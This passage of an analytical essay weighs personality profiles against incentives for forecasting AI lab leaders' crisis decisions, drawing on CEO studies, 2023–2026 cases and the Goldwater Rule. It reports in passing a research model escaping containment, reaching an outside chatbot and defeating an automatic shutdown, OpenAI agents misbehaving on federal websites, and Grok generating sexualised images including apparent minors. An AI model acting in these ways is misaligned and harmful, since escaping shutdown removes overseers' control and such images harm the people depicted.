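Winter drafted the prediction about war in December 2010, three months before Obama ordered air attacks on Libya. The article came out after the attacks, and the wording "may become involved" would also have been consistent with eight years of peace. If air attacks count as a war, the base rate is very high, since every president from Ronald Reagan to George W. Bush had attacked at least one other country. A forecaster could have used that record, without motive scores, to make the same prediction more confidently.

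Winter's predictions depended heavily on which speech he chose. Obama's 2007 speech announcing his candidacy had 11.24 power images per thousand words, not far below the inaugural figure. But Winter compared that speech with those of the other 2008 candidates, several of whom talked about power a great deal, and Obama scored slightly below average. An analyst relying on the announcement would have had no reason to make most of these predictions.

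Winter offers three explanations. Obama's advisers may have toned down his language about power during the campaign, the comparison groups may have distorted the scores, or his motives may have changed when he took office. Motives do seem to change. According to the University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run*, Winter found that the Republican senator Bob Dole talked mostly about power in the 1970s and mostly about friendship two decades later. A profile built from old speeches can therefore be out of date, even if it was accurate when the speeches were given.

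Most of the vague forecasts in these cases came true, while most of the precise ones failed. When a simple rule and a leader's profile gave different answers, no forecaster did better than the rule.

### Narcissism, overconfidence and earnings calls

Researchers who study companies have far more cases. In *It's All About Me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of American computer companies between 1992 and 2004. They couldn't give the executives personality tests, so they looked for signs of narcissism in the record: the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how prominently press releases featured him, how often he said "I" and "me" in interviews, and how far his pay exceeded that of the next-highest-paid executive.

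Chief executives who scored higher on narcissism changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had more extreme results, but on average performed no better or worse than others. The finding concerns the size of a leader's moves, not their direction, so a narcissistic lab leader might make a dramatic announcement either to stop all training or to double it.

Pronoun use, one part of the measure, has since failed a large test. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey et al., 2015) found a correlation of 0.02, close to zero, between narcissism scores and the use of words such as "I" and "me" in 4,811 people. Those people were not chief executives, and the photographs and pay may still indicate narcissism. But a large photograph can also reflect a designer's taste, and a large pay gap can reflect a weak board, so the link with bold strategy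 may not come from narcissism.

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' overconfidence by how long they held their stock options, which let them buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Because so much of their wealth already depends on the company, most executives should cash in valuable options well before they expire. Malmendier and Tate classified those who held on until the final year as overconfident. Among large American companies from 1980 to 1994, the odds of an acquisition were 65% higher under these executives. When they announced a deal, their company's shares fell by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.12% for other buyers.

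This measure has an advantage over those based on speech, because holding the options costs executives money if they are wrong. It could still reflect inside knowledge or a wish to look committed. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard et al., 2023), a meta-analysis of many later studies, also linked overconfidence to strategic risk-taking, so the general pattern does not depend on one sample.

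Other researchers have used earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss their results and take questions from analysts. In *CEO Personality and Firm Policies*, Ian Gow and colleagues (2016) trained a program to estimate five broad traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, from how chief executives spoke on these calls. They trained it on executives whose personalities had already been assessed, and it also worked on executives who were not in the training data. The estimated traits were associated with how companies borrowed, invested and performed.

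In *Measuring CEO Personality* (2019), Joseph Harrison and colleagues had raters judge chief executives' personalities from videos, then trained a program to reproduce the ratings from the executives' words. They used the program to score more than 3,000 chief executives and related the scores to changes in company strategy.

Both teams tested their programs on new people, which most profilers of presidents have not done. But they tested only whether the programs could estimate personality. The links between personality and borrowing or strategy are correlations in past data, and they may arise because boards choose leaders to suit the company. A board that wants to expand quickly, for example, will probably hire someone who sounds adventurous.

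In the most recent study, researchers at Indiana University and the University of Kentucky trained a program to detect depression from the sound of a person's voice. They used recordings of people who were not chief executives and who had completed standard questionnaires about depression, then applied the program to more than 14,500 earnings calls by S&P 500 companies between 2010 and 2021. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *AI offers a rare look inside the minds of CEOs* that companies whose chief executives the program classified as depressed faced more risk, including lawsuits and volatile share prices. A lawsuit can also make an executive sound depressed, and Nargess Golshan, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that one caused the other.

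The program classified more than 9,500 cases as depressed. Rogelberg describes them as chief executives, but they must be earnings calls, since the index contains only about 500 companies. They make up about two-thirds of all the calls, while surveys suggest that around one American adult in ten is depressed at any time. It seems more likely that the program partly misclassified the flat, careful delivery of an earnings call as a symptom than that chief executives are far unhappier than everyone else.

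Even a much better program would be unreliable for judging one person. Suppose it correctly identified 80% of depressed people and 80% of everyone else. Among 1,000 executives, of whom 100 were depressed, it would flag 80 of the depressed executives and 180 of the others, so more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would not be depressed. A forecaster can't use the study to learn anything about Altman or any other individual.

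### From hundreds of companies to one decision

Malmendier and Tate's result shows that a real difference between groups can add little to a forecast about one person. Suppose that 20% of ordinary chief executives make an acquisition in any given year. Since the odds are 65% higher for overconfident ones, about 29% of them would make one. If half of all chief executives are overconfident, a forecaster who knows only the overall rate would forecast 25% for everyone and get a Brier score of about 0.185. Identifying every overconfident executive would improve the score only to about 0.183.

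That second forecaster would do well betting across hundreds of companies, but the best forecast for one overconfident executive in one year is still no acquisition. A trait can be a well-established cause of behaviour and still barely change the probability of a particular decision.

Traits predict the average of many decisions better than they predict a single one. If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with each of 20 decisions, and the decisions have nothing else in common, its correlation with their average is about 0.67, because the other influences on each decision tend to cancel out. An analyst might therefore be able to use a trait score to predict which of two lab leaders will take more risks over the next five years, but the score would be almost no help in predicting what either would do if a model escaped.

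Measuring one person repeatedly avoids some of these problems. If a leader's complexity usually drops before he stops negotiating, the analyst can compare him with his own past record instead of with other leaders. But this requires several past confrontations. OpenAI's two halts in 2026 are too few, and neither came with any warning. The July break-in and the September incident surprised the company, so Altman's earlier statements could not have shown him preparing for them.

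### From presidents to lab leaders

The studies of heads of state mostly predict hostile acts: threats, interventions and wars. Whether a war occurs also depends partly on the opponent's conduct, but a lab can halt a training run or withhold a model without opposing anyone. It would be reasonable to try applying the findings about dominance and distrust to a dispute between a lab and a government, but they don't clearly predict whether a lab would pause.

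Experience may further weaken the link between leaders' traits and their decisions. Hermann suggested that training in foreign affairs reduces the effect of a leader's personality on foreign policy, presumably because a trained person knows the standard responses. Amodei and Hassabis both worked as researchers before they founded their labs, so in a technical emergency they might do what most researchers would do. Altman and Zuckerberg don't have research backgrounds, so by Hermann's reasoning their personalities should affect their decisions more.

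Other conditions favour the transfer. In *Personality and International Politics*, Kaarbo (2018) gives conditions much like Greenstein's for when leaders matter more, and adds difficult trade-offs, which a containment failure usually involves. This list describes when a leader's personality should affect a decision, but an analyst would still have to know which trait matters and which choice it makes more likely.

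Lab leaders also produce little comparable text. Winter can compare presidents because each gives an inaugural address at the same point in the job, but lab leaders have no such occasion. Earnings calls come closest, though of the five leaders discussed here, only Zuckerberg has held them for years as head of the company that runs the lab. Musk has a long record of calls at Tesla, where the questions are mostly about cars. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet, and OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public.

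## How lab leaders have acted in crises since 2023

Lab leaders may leave little comparable text, but they have made several high-stakes decisions in public. Five crises since 2023 allow a rough test of the views described so far. For each crisis, this section compares what happened with two predictions that an outsider could have made the day before the decision. One is based on a profile of the leader. The other is based only on the company's incentives, so it would be the same for any chief executive in that job.

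The test relies on hindsight, because anyone who writes down today what a profile "would have implied" knows the outcome and can choose the parts of the record that fit it. The test also covers only five cases, all of which made headlines, so it misses any crises that labs handled quietly.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, as O'Brien (2023) reported. Altman had spoken at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in San Francisco the day before. OpenAI had looked healthy, with about $13 billion committed by Microsoft and staff preparing to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

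Bettors on Manifold, a forecasting site that used play money, did not foresee Altman's dismissal. The site had run a market on his position since September. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), the price held steady through the autumn and collapsed on the day he was dismissed. The blog's copy of the price chart showed a gradual decline from October, apparently because of a software fault, so anyone who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that bettors had expected trouble weeks ahead.

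A profile of Altman would not have helped anyone predict his dismissal in November 2023, because the directors made that decision. One of them, Helen Toner, had co-written a paper that October that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, but Altman's quarrel with her over it became public only after the dismissal. Someone who reasoned from incentives would have confidently predicted that the board would keep Altman, since investors and most of the staff wanted him to stay.

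Altman's return was easier to anticipate. In 2008 Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that if you dropped Altman on an island of cannibals, he would be king within five years. An analyst who believed him might have given Altman good odds of winning back his job. Employees and Microsoft also had reason to want him back, because employees stood to lose their share sale and Microsoft stood to lose the team it had paid for. *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*, by Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy, reported that Altman was already discussing a return by Saturday, after overwhelming support from employees and pressure from major investors.

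Prediction market prices at first implied that Sam Altman was unlikely to return to OpenAI. A day after his dismissal, *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO*, a roundup of market prices, gave "probably not" as the answer to whether he would return within a year. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, was the favourite for the permanent job. After weekend talks failed, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The price on Polymarket, where people bet real money, implied a 10% chance that Altman would come back, then rose to 55% within 24 hours, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). On the morning of 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for his return (CoinDesk, *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement*, 2023).

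A forecaster who copied the 10% price would have had a squared error of 0.81, and one who copied the 55% price a day later would have had 0.20. Answering 50% would have scored 0.25 each time, so the market was useful only at the very end. It was also small, with 225 traders and $367,000 of trading according to Struct, a site that tracks such contracts. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* shows a forecast of 99%, but that is the final figure, not what its 179 forecasters thought while the outcome was in doubt.

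The two interim chief executives provide the best evidence in this case. Murati pushed to reinstate Altman, although an internal memo against him had relied largely on material from her. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board had chosen two quite different people to replace Altman, and within days both were working against its decision. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also changed sides. These actions seem to reflect the situation much more than anyone's character.

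Altman had presumably earned some of the staff's loyalty himself, which complicates that conclusion. Outsiders cannot separate the staff's loyalty from their financial interest in keeping him, because the share sale was in doubt without him.

### The Pentagon's demand

The closest thing to a test of two leaders under the same pressure came in February 2026. In 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By February, it wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and gave him until 27 February to drop the exclusions.

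The department said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose. It objected to letting a private supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

#### What outsiders knew about Amodei

The day before Amodei answered, his public record on this question was already unusually specific. In an essay that January, he had argued that democracies should use AI to defend themselves except in ways that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose. He said they should not use it for domestic mass surveillance, but he thought autonomous weapons had legitimate uses and needed strong safeguards. He had also shown he would oppose the administration openly when he wrote in the New York Times in 2025 against a ban Trump's allies wanted on state AI laws.

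Amodei had accepted losses on principle before. According to his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Washington had welcomed that decision, so it was a poor guide to whether he would defy Washington, even though Jerrold Post thought people usually repeat what they did last time.

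An analyst could also have used the same record to predict that Anthropic would give way. Amodei believes it is vitally important that democracies have the best AI, and Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. He also fears that reckless people will build powerful AI first, so he might reasonably have given way to ensure that a more careful company stayed involved. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally the same week as the ultimatum, so an analyst could not have assumed that it would keep every difficult commitment.

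Still, I would not be the only reader to find refusal the likelier implication, given how closely the January essay matched the dispute.

The essay is weaker as evidence, though, because Anthropic was already negotiating with the department when the essay was published. It may have been meant to support the company's side in the dispute as well as to explain its position.

Anthropic's incentives favoured a compromise. The $200 million contract was only about 1.4% of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning, but the threats were much larger. According to Amodei, the department threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to a US firm, and to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its two exclusions. A broad reading of that label could have driven away customers who also work for the military. Most chief executives would probably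 have looked for wording that both sides could accept.

#### What the two companies did

Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that its model was essential. He also offered to keep serving the military with the two exclusions in place, or to help it move to another supplier if it preferred. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

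On 4 March Anthropic received a letter confirming the designation. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts, and said the company would sue. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, in an opinion that Mowshowitz called "scathing" in *AI #162*.

Altman faced a similar demand and signed. On 26 February he told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and the next day he publicly criticised the department's threats. Hours after Trump's order, he announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. He said the agreement respected both limits and asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab. But the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law, OpenAI's technical safeguards and its security-cleared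 staff to prevent the uses those limits ruled out.

After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added explicit wording against surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that he had rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

A profile of Altman would have pointed to a deal, because he had a long record of making them and former colleagues had complained that he told different people different things. His incentives also pointed to one, since a rival had just lost its place on the classified networks. xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work, which suggests that signing was the ordinary response and that Anthropic's refusal needs explaining.

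#### Why they parted

The terms may explain a good deal. Amodei objected to relying on existing law because it has gaps. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's first agreement seemed to leave that gap open, but the March wording covered personal data bought from companies. This gave OpenAI, on paper, something close to one of the protections Anthropic had wanted.

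Nobody outside the talks knows whether the department would have offered Anthropic that wording. It had more reason to be flexible in March because it had just lost a supplier, and a senior official had by then publicly accused Amodei of lying. If the department gave Altman terms it would have denied Amodei, their different decisions are weaker evidence of how the two men differ.

The two labs' earlier commitments also differed. Anthropic would have had to remove limits from existing contracts under a public threat, which customers and staff would have seen as a surrender. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and was negotiating a new arrangement, so Altman could present the same limits as a gain. But labs can abandon their commitments, as Anthropic did that week when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. One difference between that commitment and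 the military limits is that pausing alone would have let rivals get ahead in AI development, while refusing two military uses would not.

Commercial position is a weaker explanation. Anthropic had more to lose than OpenAI because it was already on the classified networks and sold mostly to businesses, some of them defence contractors. That should have made Amodei more willing than Altman to settle. Refusing brought Anthropic many new users, and its app topped Apple's American download chart within days, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that. He may have worried more about losing researchers, but Altman had the same worry, because hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the limits.

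In a message to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei attributed the difference to motives, writing that OpenAI had cared about placating its employees while Anthropic had cared about preventing abuses. He apologised for the tone after the leak. The message is better evidence of his opinion of Altman than of Altman's reasons for signing.

Amodei's character plausibly contributed to the refusal, because he held his position while the threats grew. But Anthropic's other founders and many of its staff appear to have agreed with him, and another chief executive chosen from among them might well have refused too. A forecaster who had read Anthropic's usage policy and the contract's two exclusions would have learned little more from a profile of Amodei.

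The earlier illustration gave a split between Altman and Amodei a 58% chance if character drove their decisions and a 10% chance if the situation did, a ratio of nearly six to one, but it assumed that both faced identical pressure. If there is an even chance that the two companies faced materially different terms, and a situational forecaster would then have expected a split half the time, the 10% becomes 30% (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) and the ratio falls to about two to one. Altman also decided after seeing what had happened to Amodei, so their decisions were not independent.

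### Anthropic holds back Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first.

In late March, a misconfigured website exposed Anthropic's draft announcement, which described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking ability and said that people working on cybersecurity would get it first. Even without a profile of the company's leaders, a forecaster who had read about the leak could have put the chance of a restricted release at 90% or more the day before.

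Without the leak, Amodei's history would have helped forecasters. He was research director at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In 2022 Anthropic finished an early version of Claude but did not release it, and OpenAI then captured the market with ChatGPT. Amodei had therefore twice been involved in withholding a model, and he knew how much business a lab could lose by doing so.

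Anthropic's written rules would have been less helpful for forecasting the Mythos release. Mowshowitz points out that cybersecurity was not a major category in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, even though it was the company's main concern about Mythos. He concludes that the policy amounts to "trust me", and that Anthropic does whatever it considers responsible at the time. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders had real discretion over the release, and a profile of them should be most useful for forecasting decisions of that kind.

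Unfortunately, Anthropic also had incentives to make the same decision. According to the leaked draft, the model was very expensive to run, and Anthropic was so short of computing power that it had tightened customers' usage limits at busy times. It was also in court with a government that called it a security risk, so it was an awkward time to make a better hacking tool widely available.

Mowshowitz answers the cost explanation by arguing that a company can charge a high price and see who pays. Anthropic set its partners' price at five times that of its previous best model, so it could have offered the same price to everyone. This is slight evidence that cost wasn't the whole explanation, though public demand might still have exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity.

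A week later, OpenAI allowed only vetted users to use a version of its model that it had adapted for security work. Two companies with rather different leaders handled dangerous hacking ability in much the same way, as a forecaster who focuses on the situation would expect. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's underlying model was already public.

Anthropic's later decisions could have shown whether cost or Amodei's caution was the main reason for restricting access. If it was cost, Anthropic would probably have opened access once the model became cheap to run, but if it was caution, the company would probably have waited until defenders had repaired the worst flaws, however cheap the model became. An analyst who wanted to test the profile should have published a forecast in April of which Anthropic would do.

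### OpenAI pauses twice

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused any AI development over safety before the summer of 2026. Sam Altman's public record on slowing down was mixed. In a February 2023 essay, he wrote that the leading labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they scaled up. A month later, he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying it lacked technical detail. From this record, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a pause anywhere from 20% to 50%. Journalists later portrayed Altman as wanting to be fastest almost regardless of the consequences, which would have suggested the lower figure.

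The company's own rules were a better guide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reached the "Critical" threshold. It required the company to reduce the risk sufficiently but didn't specify how, and it let OpenAI's leaders reject their safety advisers' recommendations. This was looser than a commitment to pause, which is how Forlini describes it. But a lab that lacks the required safeguards will usually have to stop some work while it builds them.

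In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, and said its largest planned run remained on hold. Smaller runs and product work continued. Altman explained that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' abilities outpaced progress on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). His 2023 essay gives that claim some support.

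Incentives can also explain the pause in hindsight. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. But in July, someone could just as easily have pointed to the race with Anthropic and the coming share sale, and predicted that OpenAI would carry on. Since incentives could so easily explain either outcome, the fact that they fit the pause is only weak support for this explanation.

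By September, forecasters had a precedent. Altman had also endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, which had already helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Such a lawsuit discourages labs from agreeing to stop together but doesn't prevent a lab from stopping alone.

When the research model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed. OpenAI's rule covered only the affected run, so its leaders had to decide whether to stop the other runs.

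The timing of that decision is the most informative detail, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's leaders were responding to the danger or to publicity. By Condon's account, they widened the pause five days after the incident and hours after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites. They may have taken five days to understand the fault and then acted at once, or they may have waited until the news broke.

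In September, precedent predicted OpenAI's decision better than either a profile or incentives, simply because OpenAI did much the same thing as in August. Later forecasts should be easier still, since Condon reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system for doing so, which can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

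### Musk and Grok's image tools

Elon Musk probably faces the fewest constraints of any lab leader, so his decisions should reflect his character most clearly. In late December 2025, users of his social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and it complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

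Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, app stores can remove an app that makes them, and advertisers dislike them. A forecaster would therefore have expected almost any chief executive to switch the feature off within a day or two and apologise.

Musk's record suggested a slower response. In 2024 X defied orders from Brazil's Supreme Court, and Musk attacked the judge responsible. The court blocked X at the end of August, X gave in within weeks, and service resumed in October. An analyst following Post's advice to look for similar circumstances would have expected mockery, then resistance, then a retreat once governments began blocking access. But xAI had responded faster in July 2025, apologising within days after Grok praised Hitler. A Turkish court had already ordered a block on some of Grok's content by then, so Musk's companies did not always resist when governments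 stepped in.

Events followed the Brazilian pattern fairly closely. Musk first responded to some of the pictures with laughing emojis. On 3 January he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the blame on users. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found it still sometimes produced such images.

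Musk's profile was a better guide than incentives to how he would behave and how long he would take. Either would have been enough to predict the eventual restriction. Incentives could also explain the delay if the controversy was, for a while, bringing Grok attention and new users. But other labs also want attention, and none of their leaders had handled a comparable scandal this way.

In the table below, "unclear" means that the accounts predicted the same outcome or that the record supports more than one reading.

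| Case | Profile of the leader | Incentives alone | Rules, commitments or precedent | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | No help; the directors decided | Expected him to stay | None | None of them |
| Altman's return, 2023 | Favoured a return, vaguely | Favoured a return | None | Incentives |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon, 2026 | Favoured refusal, but allowed compromise | Favoured compromise | Favoured refusal | Unclear between profile and commitments |
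| OpenAI signs with the Pentagon, 2026 | Favoured a deal | Favoured a deal | Favoured a deal | Unclear |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | Favoured restriction | Favoured restriction | Leaked plan gave the answer | Unclear between profile and incentives |
| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Pointed both ways | Pointed both ways | Favoured some kind of pause | Written rule |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Leaned towards a pause | Pointed both ways | Favoured a pause | Precedent |
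| xAI restricts Grok, 2026 | Expected resistance, then retreat | Expected a quick restriction | Pointed both ways | Profile, on manner and timing |

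## Whether it is right to profile living people

Musk's record helped predict how he would handle the Grok scandal, so profiles of lab leaders may sometimes be useful. Many psychiatrists would still object to publishing one, because some psychiatrists once disgraced the profession by judging a politician they had not examined.

### A magazine survey and the rule that followed

In July 1964 the Republican Party nominated Barry Goldwater, a senator from Arizona, for president. Ralph Ginzburg, publisher of the magazine Fact, and his editor Warren Boroson decided to produce a special issue on Goldwater's mind. They asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether he was psychologically fit to serve. Of the 2,417 who replied, 571 said they did not know enough about him, 657 said he was fit and 1,189 said he was not. Ginzburg and Boroson announced on the cover, as Time reported, that 1,189 psychiatrists thought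 him unfit, which was fewer than one in ten of those they had asked.

Goldwater lost the election and sued for libel. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969), describes how the two men worked. Before doing any research, Boroson wrote to one of Goldwater's opponents that the profile would trace Goldwater's belligerence to doubts about his masculinity. He then marked damaging passages in books and articles and skipped complimentary ones, even in the same paragraph. Ginzburg concluded that Goldwater was paranoid without asking any expert to check, and cited two college psychology courses as his qualification. He also rewrote psychiatrists' replies, cutting remarks that favoured Goldwater and adding sentences of his own.

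The jury awarded Goldwater $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the award, and in 1970 the Supreme Court declined to review it, though two justices dissented on free-speech grounds.

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) adopted the Goldwater Rule in 1973. It allows psychiatrists to explain psychiatric issues in general, but makes it unethical to offer a professional opinion on a public figure without an examination and proper authorisation. *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (Martin-Joy, 2017) traces decades of disagreement over what the rule covers. The APA has mostly preferred a narrow reading, under which it covers only comments to the media. A broad reading would also condemn routine work for courts, insurers and the CIA.

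Jerrold Post faced an ethics complaint after the New York Times reported on his presentation to Congress about Saddam Hussein. He says the APA cleared him. In 2008 its ethics committee told him that profiles of "historical figures" were acceptable if they were peer-reviewed and contained no diagnosis, but it did not make clear who counts as historical.

In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump took office, the APA's ethics committee defined a professional opinion as any comment on a person's behaviour, speech or emotional state that draws on psychiatric training. Even saying that a politician is not ill would count. The rule's text stayed the same, as MDedge notes, but several prominent psychiatrists accused the APA of broadening it.

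The APA does not appear to have changed the rule in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026, Lesaca was still asking for reform in *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence* (2026). That month, a group of physicians publicly declared Trump unfit for office, according to MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026). In October, IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026) described the rule as binding only APA members.

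The American Medical Association tells doctors not to diagnose public figures they have not examined, and the president of the American Psychological Association has said much the same to psychologists, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*. Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017) reports that the American Psychoanalytic Association would consider such a statement unprofessional but not an ethical violation. By 2017 the American Psychiatric Association had never penalised a member for breaking the Goldwater Rule, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

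So the rule does not stop a political scientist from counting the verbs Altman uses, or a journalist or forecaster from writing about him. Whether they should follow it anyway depends on how good its reasoning is.

### Examination, consent and harm

The APA's committee argues that psychiatrists who comment on a stranger abandon their own methods, which require an examination, and evaluate someone who has not agreed to it. Patients who see this happen may wonder how carefully their own doctors reached a diagnosis. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on the Goldwater Rule* (Martin-Joy, 2017), former APA president Paul Appelbaum's first concern is harm to the public figure. Appelbaum also worries that careless comments will discourage people from seeking treatment. Meredith Levine, a specialist in journalism ethics, supports the Goldwater Rule because, she argues, reporters need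 a simple story and will probably distort even a psychiatrist's careful comments.

Post appealed to public safety. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient threatens. Post wanted a similar duty in cases involving public figures. He thought a psychiatrist who knew better would be wrong to keep quiet if amateur diagnoses were circulating in government and could lead officials to mishandle a crisis.

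The APA's committee replied that the Tarasoff duty concerns what a therapist learns from treating or evaluating someone, whereas the police and other agencies can read public information for themselves. That reply defeats the analogy, but officials can still misread the facts even when they have them all. Post's argument therefore depends on his having read the facts better than the officials did, and his record on Saddam does not clearly show that he could.

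In *The Goldwater Rule*, the psychologists Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) challenge the rule's scientific basis. They argue that unstructured interviews are of questionable validity and that the APA has overlooked research on two other kinds of evidence, reports from people who know someone well and the record of that person's life. This is persuasive up to a point, because a charming liar can mislead an interviewer for an hour but would find it much harder to fake twenty years of decisions. However, outsiders studying a lab leader mostly have accounts from former colleagues who chose to talk to a reporter, which are different from questionnaires that informants fill in for a researcher in confidence.

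*Questioning the Goldwater Rule* (Davis, 2018) argues that being able to judge someone at a distance does not settle whether one should. Scott Lilienfeld had taken a largely similar view, telling Emory University (2017) that diagnosing someone at a distance requires great discretion and a thorough investigation. In *Goldwater Rule*, a reply to critics, Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) proposed a "Goldwater Guideline", under which psychologists would usually refrain from diagnosing public figures but could make exceptions.

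Kroll and Pouncey (2016), in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, point out that insurers, expert witnesses and biographers diagnose people without interviewing them. The APA's committee answers that in such work a court or other authorised party requests the opinion and limits its use. So, oddly, a psychiatrist may secretly profile a leader for a government that wants to coerce him, but may not publish a milder assessment that he could read and dispute. An APA task force considered secret profiles in 1976 and worried mainly that they might leak. Martin-Joy notes that it did not mention the danger to an enemy leader profiled in wartime.

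### Diagnosing, scoring and forecasting

The strength of these objections differs greatly between diagnosis, content analysis and forecasting. Most of them concern diagnosis, which is a claim that somebody has an illness. A content-analysis score describes words a person chose to say in public, and a forecast gives the probability of an act.

| Objection | Diagnosing an illness | Scoring speech | Forecasting an act |
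|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | Serious, since symptoms may not show in public | Slight, since anyone can recount the words | Slight, since the outcome will test the forecast |
| No consent | Serious, since health is private | Depends on what the score is meant to reveal | Slight, if the evidence is public |
| Harm to the person | Serious and hard to undo | Moderate, since "distrustful" sounds like a verdict | Usually small, though it may invite pressure |
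| Harm to psychiatry | Serious, if a psychiatrist does it | Small | Small |

*Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* recounts the psychiatrist Allen Frances's argument that most diagnoses of leaders lack validity, partly because the leaders probably show none of the distress or impairment that a disorder involves. A face-to-face interview would therefore not make most of these diagnoses valid.

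Scoring a person's speech can turn into diagnosis. Researchers ran a depression detector over earnings calls and ended up with a medical label for each call. The executives' agreement to let investors hear them did not amount to consent to a health check. Counting how often an executive blames outsiders avoids this problem, as long as the analyst does not call the result paranoia.

Suppose a forecaster knows that an executive has broken four of his last five public assurances. Diagnosing him with a disorder would add nothing to the forecast unless the forecaster also knew how often people with that disorder break their word in similar jobs.

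### How a clinical label spread in 2026

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman's honesty by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. An unnamed OpenAI board member told them that Altman had "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath* (Landymore, 2026), an article about the investigation on the technology site Futurism, reported that the board member had called Altman a literal "sociopath". This dropped the word "almost" and turned a remark about one trait into a claim about his whole character.

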